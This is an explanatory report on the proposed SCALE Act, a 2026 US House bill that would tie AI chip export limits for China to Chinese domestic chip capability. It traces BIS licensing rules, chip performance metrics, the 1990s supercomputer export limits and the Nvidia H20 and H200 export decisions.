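# The SCALE Act: a proposed moving limit on US AI chip exports to China

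## What the SCALE Act proposes and the terms it uses

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, is a bill that would limit the AI chips American companies may sell to China according to what China can make itself. Representative John Moolenaar, a Republican from Michigan, introduced it as H.R. 8306 on 15 April 2026 and announced it on 21 April. It went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and, for some provisions, to the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. Each year the Commerce Department would measure the AI hardware that China makes and has. It would then set a moving limit, refusing licences for any chip that performs more than 10 percent better than the best one China makes in quantity. It would also apply a cap, presuming against any sale that would bring the AI hardware of China and other listed adversaries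 above 5 percent of the amount in the United States.

Section 2 of the bill, its statement of policy, contains two conflicting aims. One is to keep adversaries dependent on American and allied suppliers and crowd Chinese chipmakers out of their own market, which requires selling chips to China. The other is to limit those sales enough to stop any adversary from building a stock of AI hardware that approaches parity with that of the US. The moving limit is meant to allow some sales, and the cap is meant to keep their total small. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), Moolenaar presented the combination as good for both business and security.

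Moolenaar chairs that select committee, but it cannot send the bill to the House floor because the resolution that created it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), gave it no legislative jurisdiction. Its members can investigate, hold hearings and pass proposals to the standing committees, but only the standing committees can act on a bill. For the SCALE Act, that chiefly means Foreign Affairs, which handles export control legislation. On 22 April 2026, Foreign Affairs advanced a different chip bill, introduced on the same day as Moolenaar's, that would require a State Department study of how well the chip controls on China work. The American Institute of Physics records that vote in its bill tracker entry, *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026).

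The Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export rules, would do most of the executive branch's work. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, would help design the metrics and carry out the assessments, but the Secretary of Commerce alone would set the limit.

### Why AI chips need an export licence

An AI chip is a "dual-use" good, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President authority over exports of such goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that authority through a set of regulations and the Commerce Control List, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on why BIS controls it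 and where it is going.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it listed AI chips because advanced chips train AI models that can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the military uses BIS had in mind, including automatic target recognition, hypersonic missile guidance and cyber attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) adds that Chinese policy deliberately turns commercial technology to military use, so a buyer's civilian status is only limited reassurance. It also notes that Washington wants to preserve its own lead in chips and computing. In 2023, CSET considered it an open question how far the controls would slow Chinese weapons programmes.

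The SCALE Act takes its definition of "AI hardware" from the control list. Category 3A090 covers chips, and category 4A090 covers computers and circuit assemblies that contain them. A ".z" suffix marks goods from other categories, such as encryption equipment, that reach the same performance thresholds. Commerce could add items by regulation. Unless it did, the bill would not cover chips too weak for category 3A090, so the moving limit would apply only above a performance threshold that BIS has already set.

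### How BIS decides on a licence

A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to a Chinese customer applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* rules, officials examine the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. Within nine days they must decide, ask for more information or refer the application to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may all review it. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and if it does not respond in that time, the rules treat it as having no objection.

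If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides, and a dissenting department can appeal to two higher bodies in turn and then to the President. The process should take no more than 90 days, not counting some steps, such as a government check on the buyer. Before denying an application, BIS sends the applicant a written notice with the legal basis and, where security permits, the specific reasons. The applicant has 20 days to respond and, once a denial is final, 45 days to appeal.

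Much depends on the default from which officials start. There are three that matter for this bill:

- **Policy of denial.** BIS refuses applications of the given kind, apart from any exceptions in the rules. The controls on Russia are a working example. The law firm guide ArentFox Schiff's *Licensing Policy* describes a general policy of denial, with more open review for a few matters such as flight safety and humanitarian needs.
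- **Presumption of denial.** BIS refuses unless the applicant overcomes a strong default against approval. The gap between this and a policy of denial can be narrow in practice: some lawyers, the Congressional Research Service notes, describe the presumption as "effectively barring" exports.
- **Case-by-case review.** BIS weighs each application with no default towards refusal or approval.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved exports to China of one group of chips, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS predicted about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when denial is not the default.

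The SCALE Act would use the two stricter defaults. A policy of denial would apply to chips above the moving limit, and a presumption of denial would apply to sales that exceeded the aggregate cap. The House Select Committee on China describes exports below the limit as "permitted", which is looser than the bill's wording. Under Section 4, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to approve a sale. A chip below the limit would not be refused automatically, but its seller would still need a licence, and the buyer could be on the Entity List, a BIS register of organisations that face extra licence requirements on security or foreign policy grounds.

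### How regulators measure a chip

A limit of "110 percent of the performance" of a Chinese chip requires a definition of performance. The bill requires Commerce to measure computing power, interconnect bandwidth and memory. BIS already defines most of these terms.

The measure of computing power is total processing performance, or TPP. A chip can work with numbers of different lengths, typically 16, 8 or 4 bits, and it gets through more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. To find the TPP, one takes the chip's peak speed at each length, in trillions of operations per second, multiplies it by the number of bits, and keeps the highest result:

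TPP = the highest value of (trillions of operations per second × bit length)

By industry convention, multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total counts as two operations. CSET explains that the speed must also be the one for "dense" matrices. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200, but that figure relies on "sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros in a matrix. The dense figure is half as large, about 1,979 trillion. Multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip runs at about half the speed, so its TPP is the same. BIS's 2023 threshold for the most tightly controlled data centre chips was 4,800, less than a third of the H200's TPP.

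Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The area excludes memory stacks and dies made with older, flat transistors. The H200's logic die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is roughly 19. BIS introduced the measure in 2023 because buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Lowering the TPP threshold to 1,600 alone would have covered gaming chips and discontinued data centre chips that BIS did not want to control. BIS therefore applied the lower threshold only to data centre chips that also had a density of at least 5.92, a sign of newer and more efficient designs. The SCALE Act does not require density as a metric, though Commerce could include it.

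Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can exchange data with its attached memory. In the January 2026 rule, BIS counts all traffic between the processor and its memory chips, whether or not they share a package. Interconnect bandwidth is how fast the chip can exchange data with chips outside its package, added up in both directions over all its inputs and outputs. Nvidia lists the H200's memory bandwidth as 4,800 gigabytes per second and the bandwidth of its main link to other chips as 900 gigabytes per second.

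Which of these matters most depends on the job. Training a model means processing large batches of text at once, so the chip uses each number it fetches from memory many times, and arithmetic tends to be the bottleneck. That makes TPP the natural measure. A large training run also spreads the work over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so slow links leave chips idle.

Running a finished language model is different, because it produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With the simplest method, the chip has to read the entire model from memory for every token. A model with 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make it up), stored at one byte each, fills 70 gigabytes. An H200 can read that much about 69 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 69 tokens a second. Each token needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion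 in all, so 69 tokens a second requires just under 10 trillion operations a second, about half a percent of what the chip can do. Operators serve many users together to use the idle capacity, but memory bandwidth often remains the constraint.

Nvidia's past products for China show how a company can adapt its chips when a rule relies on one of these measures. After the first controls in 2022, Nvidia reduced the speed of the link between chips on its A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result as the A800, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS concluded that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in 2023 it dropped interconnect speed from its criteria. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had fewer computing cores but high memory bandwidth, which suited it to running models. The SCALE Act would restore interconnect bandwidth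 as a criterion, alongside the other measures.

### Which countries and companies the bill covers

Moolenaar's announcement is about China, but the bill's restrictions apply to any "entity of concern", a term that depends on a list of countries. Section 5 names China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as countries of concern. Another country could be added only if it was in Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, on 1 January 2026, and if the Secretary of State designated it and published a notice. Belarus, for example, is in the group but would not be a country of concern until the Secretary took both steps.

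An organisation is an entity of concern, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, if it meets any one of four tests:

- It exists under the laws of a country of concern.
- It has its principal place of business in one.
- People or organisations from such countries hold more than 10 percent of its ultimate beneficial ownership, directly or indirectly.
- The government of such a country owns or controls it, or it acts on that government's behalf.

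The ownership test goes well beyond current practice. Since 2023, BIS has looked mainly at where buyers are headquartered. According to CSET, an exporter needs a licence to send a controlled chip almost anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Both this headquarters test and the bill's ownership test cover a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. A cloud company in Singapore with local management and an 11 percent Chinese shareholder is not covered by the headquarters test, because it has no Chinese parent, but it would be an entity of concern under the SCALE Act.

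Nationality alone is enough for a shareholder to count, so a stake held by a Chinese citizen living in California would count the same as one held by a fund in Shanghai. Small stakes also add up, because the 10 percent may belong to "one or more" holders. A start-up with a handful of investors could probably work out how much such shareholders own. This would be harder for a publicly traded company, because its owners change daily, many of them hold shares through funds, and the bill has no rule for tracing stakes through intermediaries.

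## Before July 2025: how limits on computer and chip exports were set

The United States has limited computer exports based on performance since the 1980s. The nearest precedent for the SCALE Act is the 1990s limit on supercomputer exports, a fixed number that the government revised seven times in less than a decade. Officials decided when to raise the limit and by how much, without a formula and often after computer makers complained that it was out of date.

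### Supercomputer limits from 1984 to 2002

Under a 1984 arrangement, the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, jointly controlled exports of about ten named machines. Officials also controlled new models that exceeded an informal threshold of 100 million floating-point operations (calculations with decimal numbers) per second. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, reports that manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary because the governments did not publish the terms. In 1991 the two governments stopped naming machines and set a limit of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP today, MTOPS accounted for both a machine's speed and the length of the numbers it worked with. Regulators could calculate it from the hardware alone.

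The limit was out of date within two years. In February 1993, an employee of Silicon Graphics, a maker of graphics workstations, urged the visiting President Clinton to lift it because the company's workstations now exceeded it. The US government wanted a limit of 2,000 MTOPS but agreed to 1,500 in talks with Japan, and the new limit took effect in February 1994.

In January 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and it had one limit for civilian buyers and a lower one for military buyers. Below the limit, an exporter needed no individual licence. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report, trace the later increases:

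| Announced | Civilian buyers in China (MTOPS) | Military buyers in China (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

GAO, the audit agency of Congress, calculated in *Export Controls* (2002) that the limit had risen nearly a thousandfold in eight years. Faster chips explain only part of that increase. In late 1997 testimony, the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, cited a doubling of chip performance every 18 months, which gives a factor of about 40 over eight years. Some of the rest was catching up, because the 195 limit was already out of date when the increases began. Some came from machines with many processors, since the 190,000 limit corresponded to a 32-processor server.

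If the government had left the 1996 limit for civilian buyers unchanged, it would have applied to many home computers by 2004. Most new desktop computers that year reached between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

### Why a workable limit has a floor

The 1996 limits drew on the Stanford study, which makes the clearest argument for tying an export limit to what an adversary can already get. Goodman and colleagues start from three premises, all of which must hold for a control to be worth having. Important military problems must require powerful computers, some country of concern must have the scientists and the military industry to work on those problems, and the computers must have features that make it possible to control their export.

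The third premise sets a floor for the limit. The floor is the performance of the best computers whose spread governments cannot in practice prevent, or of the best computers that countries of concern already have from their own or other non-Western sources, whichever is higher. A limit below the floor burdens exporters without denying those countries anything, and makes the whole system of controls less credible. Whether governments can stop a computer from spreading depends on factors such as its size, how many units the makers have sold, how many dealers handle it and how easily a buyer can upgrade it. The study put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and projected that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

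Military needs set the upper bound. Goodman and colleagues looked for uses that required slightly more computing power than the lower bound, because a limit above that point would allow the export of computers capable of those uses. They found a group of research and development tasks starting at around 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, at around 10,000. A limit between about 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS therefore satisfied all three premises in 1995.

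That gap tends to close because the floor rises with each generation of computers, while the power needed for a given task stays level or falls as software improves. Once the floor exceeds the power a task needs, export controls can no longer keep that task out of reach. The study therefore recommended a review at least every twelve months, noting that the government tended to put reviews off until industry pressure became contentious. In a 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

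The SCALE Act would adopt part of this framework by requiring a yearly measurement and setting the limit just above what China makes. But the floor argument shows only that a limit below the adversary's level is futile. The study describes three ways to choose a limit above that level. The government can stay close to the floor and control whatever it can, go up to the least demanding military use that controls still affect, or go higher still if the extra sales are large and the military uses given up are few. The bill takes the first approach, with a 10 percent margin that does not depend on what any military task requires. It also measures only chips made in China, whereas the Stanford floor includes foreign machines that reach the adversary despite the controls.

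### What counts as already available

GAO did not accept the study's evidence or the decision based on it. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the study offered no empirical analysis to show that governments could not control computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Its criteria were also loose; for example, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. Officials did not follow the study consistently either. They set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the study's floor, and could not explain why.

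GAO also surveyed the market and came to a different conclusion, that countries such as China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad and had to follow US rules. Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls, and the machines that Russia, China and India built were thought to have limited capabilities.

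Much of this disagreement comes from the definition of "available". The Stanford study counted American machines that leaked through dealers and resale. GAO used the legal concept of foreign availability, which counts only supply from outside the United States. That concept survives in part 768 of the export regulations. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign availability described*, the Secretary of Commerce must find four things:

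- The item is comparable in quality to the controlled American one.
- The country in question can actually get it.
- It comes from a non-US source.
- There is enough of it to make the US control ineffective.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definitions, an item that the country produces itself passes the second test, so China's own output can count. For a country like China, a control is "ineffective" if keeping it would not restrict the country's access to goods that contribute significantly to its military potential.

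The SCALE Act would turn two of these criteria into numbers. It would measure comparable quality by a performance ratio and sufficient quantity by the production test, under which a Chinese chip counts only if its production could meet at least a quarter of annual demand among entities of concern. The bill would also have Commerce reassess the whole market every year, whereas Part 768 deals with particular items, typically after a company submits evidence that foreign rivals supply them.

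Part 768 probably could not be used to challenge the present chip controls, because it covers items under "national security" controls, a formal label in the regulations. BIS's reasons for controlling AI chips are largely military, but Rhodium Group's *Freeze in Place* (2022) lists the justification for the new control categories of October 2022 as regional stability and anti-terrorism, which are different labels.

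### How Congress and its auditors treated the increases

The 1996 change cut the number of computer export licences from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997, by GAO's count. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer in China or Russia was civilian or military, and some judged wrongly or did not try. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 17 computers illegally, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. A Sun Microsystems machine was found at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha and was returned to the United States in November 1997.

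That month Congress tightened the rules in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998. Exporters had to notify Commerce before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If another department objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. To raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, the President had to send Congress a written justification and then wait six months. At the 18-month doubling rate, chips became about 26 percent faster during that wait. By 2001 the wait was down to 60 days, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of Feburary 3, 2006*.

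The Clinton administration had opposed the provision. The Bureau of Export Administration told Congress that "we cannot control the uncontrollable" and predicted that a limit of 2,000 MTOPS would cover video games within a year or two. It argued that enforcing obsolete limits took staff away from more serious cases.

Under the act, each justification had to cover the foreign supply of computers with performance between the old and new limits, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on US security. GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), those of February and August 2000 covered only selected military uses. They also left out clusters, in which a buyer links many ordinary computers to work as one. Clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. The SCALE Act's aggregate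 cap addresses a similar problem, since a limit on each chip does not restrict how many chips a buyer can connect.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 had the weakest justification. The White House told Congress that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, and that such machines would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten companies and found that only Unisys was making one. None of the others planned to make one that year, and some had no plans at all. The forecast had come from industry representatives. Commerce officials said they had done no foreign availability study because industry had made its case informally. Demand was also small. In 2001, Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved all but one.

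Commerce replied that it had consulted every relevant department and studied the world market. The State Department acknowledged gaps in the justification but argued that clustering had made the machines impossible to control anyway. Clusters of 70,000 MTOPS were a reason to doubt a limit of 28,000, but they fell well short of 190,000. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis had also concluded that a cluster was not equivalent to a single powerful machine.

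This episode shows a risk in any limit that rises with availability, including a moving one, because sellers know the market best and gain from a high estimate. The bill's production test would offer some protection, because a chip that a company had announced but barely begun to make would not raise the limit. Commerce would still need its own figures for Chinese output, and in 2002 senior officials told GAO that the department lacked the resources for such assessments.

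In April 2006, Commerce replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains. The formula counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI chips mostly operate on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the government needed another measure when it decided to control their export.

### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the limits

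In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to export a chip to China if it both reached 4,800 on the scale now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule also covered chips made abroad with US technology, so companies could not avoid it by manufacturing in Taiwan. The thresholds closely matched Nvidia's A100, which had a TPP of 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second.

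The limit covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing a chip's links without reducing its computing power, as it did with the A800. Nvidia also slowed the 900 GB/s links of the newer H100 to make the H800, which kept a TPP of about 15,800. China could therefore legally buy a chip with more than three times the threshold computing power. Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* notes that Intel likewise released a scaled-down version of its Gaudi 2 chip.

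The Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping link speed as a condition. The strictest control now covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A second band covered weaker data centre chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

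The new limit was low enough to affect consumer goods from the start. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that had been on sale for a year, had a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia soon released a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

Nvidia's next data centre chip for China, the H20, also fell below the second band. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. Nvidia built it on the same large die as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, but disabled much of the computing capacity. That gives a density of about 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2.

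Under the revision, the best Nvidia data centre chip that China could legally buy fell from about 15,800 to 2,368 in TPP, the measure BIS had chosen. This 85 percent cut made training large models much harder. But the rule set no limit on memory bandwidth, and the H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, against 3,350 for the standard H100. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank the Institute for Progress, puts the H20 ahead of the banned H100 by 20 percent at running models. The H20's lead in memory bandwidth is almost exactly the same, as one would expect when memory is the bottleneck.

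The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that static thresholds fall out of step with technology and force repeated rule changes. The history of the supercomputer limits supports this. The A800 and H20 show a different weakness. In each case, Nvidia met the limits while preserving a capability that the rule did not restrict on its own, which was computing power in the A800 and memory bandwidth in the H20. A moving limit would not fix this by itself, because a company can design a chip to 110 percent of a Chinese product's performance as easily as to a TPP of 4,800. The government would also have to measure everything that makes a chip useful.

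### The H20 ban of April 2025

The Institute for Progress urged BIS to block H20 shipments under an existing rule on goods for Chinese supercomputers, without waiting for new thresholds. In April 2025 the government took a similar course, notifying Nvidia directly that the H20 now needed a licence for China and citing the risk that buyers would use it in a supercomputer there. Nvidia told investors on 15 April that the requirement would last indefinitely and that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and related commitments.

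The H20 restriction was formally a licence requirement, but it stopped the sales. It also applied to any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The benchmark was a named product, as it had been for supercomputers in 1984. BIS did not change the thresholds it had published in 2023. In July 2025 the administration reversed its decision on the H20.

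## July 2025 to March 2026: the moving limit is proposed and H200 sales are allowed

On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to license sales of the H20 to China, three months after stopping them. Kurtenbach (2025), in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently met President Trump and lobbied against the restriction along with other technology executives. They argued that the restriction held American companies back in one of the world's largest markets and could push other countries towards Chinese technology. By April, three Chinese firms had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion, and the Institute for Progress calculated that these orders would more than double China's stock of the chip.

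Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision on CNBC the next day, saying the United States would keep its three best chips from China and sell the fourth best. He wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). He also tied the decision to negotiations with Beijing over rare earth minerals. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and wanted American companies to take sales from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips (Lowe 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

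Lutnick's remarks mixed two standards. "Fourth best" ranks a chip against other American chips. But Lutnick also wanted to "keep one step ahead of what they can build", as Quartz quotes him, which depends on what China can make. The two standards set different limits whenever America's fourth-best chip is more than one step ahead of China's best.

### Moolenaar's letter of 18 July

Moolenaar argued for the second yardstick in a letter to Lutnick that the House Select Committee on China (2025) released on 18 July. Moolenaar wrote that the controls were meant to keep the Chinese military from developing advanced AI, so the H20 should be judged by how far it exceeded the chips that Chinese buyers could get at home in useful numbers. He called measuring it against other American chips "the wrong comparison". He asked Commerce to set a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above current Chinese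 capability, but the letter did not quantify "slightly" or name the measures to use.

The choice of measure matters even for the H20, because a benchmark based on TPP alone would have allowed its sale. Moolenaar wrote that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Huawei could make, particularly in memory. This was wrong for computing power. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a think tank paper that his letter cites, gives Huawei's Ascend 910B 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. At 16 bits, that is a TPP of roughly 4,500 to 6,400, about two to three times the H20's 2,368. The H20's strength was its memory bandwidth.

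The letter also addressed the objection that a ban would send Chinese buyers to Huawei. Moolenaar thought this unlikely because Huawei could not make enough chips. He used a figure from June testimony to Congress by Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, who said Huawei could make only about 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Moolenaar did not include Kessler's warning in the same testimony, reported in Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly.

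Four days later, Moolenaar stated his disagreement with the administration more narrowly in two speeches. Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* reports that he accepted the basic case for sales, that they spread American technology and paid for the next generation of chips. He objected to selling hardware so far ahead of China's own that it could let China's military leap forward.

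### The rolling technical threshold

Moolenaar set out a full plan in a second letter to Lutnick, dated 25 August and also released by the House Select Committee on China (2025). He called the moving limit a "rolling technical threshold". Under it, American companies could sell chips that were at most marginally better than the most advanced chip China could produce domestically at "a commercially relevant scale". The letter again gave no numbers, which the SCALE Act later supplied with its 10 percent margin and its production test.

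BIS would define the threshold by TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. Moolenaar described these as measures that BIS already used for AI chips, but the published limits used only TPP and performance density. The other two appeared in the April notice that stopped H20 sales. The letter did not specify whether a chip had to stay under the threshold on all four measures. This matters for chips like the H20, which was behind Huawei's chips on one measure and ahead on another.

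The intelligence agencies would provide the information by assessing each year how good China's chips were and how many it could make. They would need medium or high confidence in their assessments, the upper two of the three levels they use. Moolenaar did not explain what BIS should do if they had only low confidence.

The letter also proposed a second limit, which would hold China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's, to prevent what Moolenaar called "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips". BIS would add up China's own production and the chips sold into China, and could refuse a licence for a chip below the threshold if the sale would push the total over the limit. Moolenaar did not mention smuggled chips. It is also unclear whether the 10 percent applied to a year's new chips or to all installed chips. The SCALE Act uses installed chips and lowers the limit to 5 percent.

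The plan would also have applied the threshold to remote access, so that Chinese companies could rent only the chips they were allowed to import. They could already rent more advanced chips from American cloud providers, which Moolenaar considered a loophole. Providers would have to verify their customers' identities, log each computing job, and refuse military users and anyone training a frontier AI model. Moolenaar also saw a commercial benefit, because cloud companies would buy the chips from American makers and Chinese customers would still depend on American hardware. The plan would also have given American buyers priority over Chinese buyers when chips were scarce.

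Moolenaar argued in part that chipmakers' interests differ from those of the rest of the American AI industry. When Nvidia sells a good chip to a Chinese AI company, it earns money, but Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic face a stronger competitor. For this reason Moolenaar rejected any threshold tied to American technology, such as the fourth-best chip or one with half the performance of the best. These thresholds rise every time Nvidia releases a new product, even if China has made no progress.

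### Where the 14 million figure came from

Both letters compared Huawei's 200,000 chips with about 14 million that American companies would deploy in 2025, a ratio of 70 to 1. The footnotes cite the CSIS paper for the 14 million figure, but they name the wrong authors and give the date as 17 July 2024. The paper is by Harithas (2025), and CSIS published it in February 2025. It can't date from 2024, because it discusses a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025.

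The paper gives the number as a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that American AI labs and cloud companies would deploy 14.3 million AI chips in the United States. But the same sentence includes a projection for Huawei of 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of 2025, nine times the figure in the letters. Moolenaar had taken the American and Chinese numbers from different sources. With both numbers from SemiAnalysis, the ratio is 8 to 1.

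Kessler's estimate was more recent, and Commerce could draw on intelligence that SemiAnalysis did not have, so 200,000 may well have been closer to what Huawei could make in China. The American figure of 14.3 million chips makes more sense as a running total than as deployments in 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* later put all the AI computing power sold worldwide, over several years, at the equivalent of just over 15 million Nvidia H100s, although some of the 14.3 million chips would have been weaker than an H100.

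The error matters for the proposed cap. If BIS had counted chips, the cap would have been 10 percent of 14 million, or 1.4 million. American companies could have sold China another 1.2 million chips with Huawei at 200,000, but none with Huawei at 1.8 million, because China would have been over the cap. Counting by computing power would have reduced Huawei's total, since its chips are weaker, but the number of chips American companies could sell would still have depended mostly on whose estimate BIS accepted.

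### The H200 decision of December 2025

China told its companies not to buy the H20, according to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026). Trump then announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, Fortune (2025) reports. Sales of the newer Blackwell chips and the coming Rubin generation remained banned. The government would take 25 percent of the H200 sales, up from the 15 percent the White House had suggested in August, and would treat AMD and Intel the same way. In less than five months, the administration had moved from allowing Nvidia's fourth-best chip to allowing the H200, which Engadget's *NVIDIA can now sell its high-end AI chips* describes as the company's second-best.

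The H200's TPP is about 15,800, 6.7 times the H20's 2,368, but its memory bandwidth is only a fifth higher. The Institute for Progress estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20 overall, according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ. Allowing H200 sales again gave China access to the computing power of the H800, this time without that chip's slower links.

Officials saw the H200 as a compromise between selling China Blackwell chips and selling it nothing, which they believed would help Huawei, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in Pakistan Today's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Chinese capability was also a factor. Bloomberg reported that White House officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a system of Blackwell chips. They had also seen estimates that Huawei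 could make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

So the administration was using a version of Moolenaar's own standard. In a letter of 12 December, Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2025), disputed the measurement, pointing out that CloudMatrix needed more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's NVL72 (384 compared with 72). If the two systems perform equally well, each Huawei chip has about 19 percent of the performance of a Blackwell chip. A moving limit that compared whole systems could therefore have allowed Blackwell sales, while one that compared single chips would have ruled them out by a wide margin.

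Moolenaar also questioned whether the 910C was a Chinese chip. The analysis firm TechInsights had found that the chip's critical components came from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a company that was secretly buying for Huawei. After Commerce acted against that trade, Huawei would have to rely on Chinese factories, and Moolenaar doubted that they could make the 910C in quantity, "or even at all". As evidence he cited Huawei's next design, the 910D, which a Chinese manufacturer would produce and which he described as less capable. If a limit is based on what China can make, an agency could set it too high by counting chips that are sold in China under a Chinese brand but depend on foreign components.

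Moolenaar asked for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026. BIS released its rule on 13 January.

### The January 2026 rule

The rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened case-by-case review to chips with both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, is much closer, at about 20,900 and 6,000, so BIS seems to have set the limits just above it. Applicants must also report interconnect bandwidth, which has no limit.

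This was a fixed limit, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose the numbers to fit two American products. In the BIS announcement, Kessler defended the limit by saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". That technology was American, and the thresholds do not refer to what China can make.

In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire describes the newly permitted chips as 13 times more powerful than those permitted before. That figure appears to compare the new TPP limit of 21,000 with the lowest of the 2023 thresholds, 1,600. The new limit is about nine times the H20's TPP.

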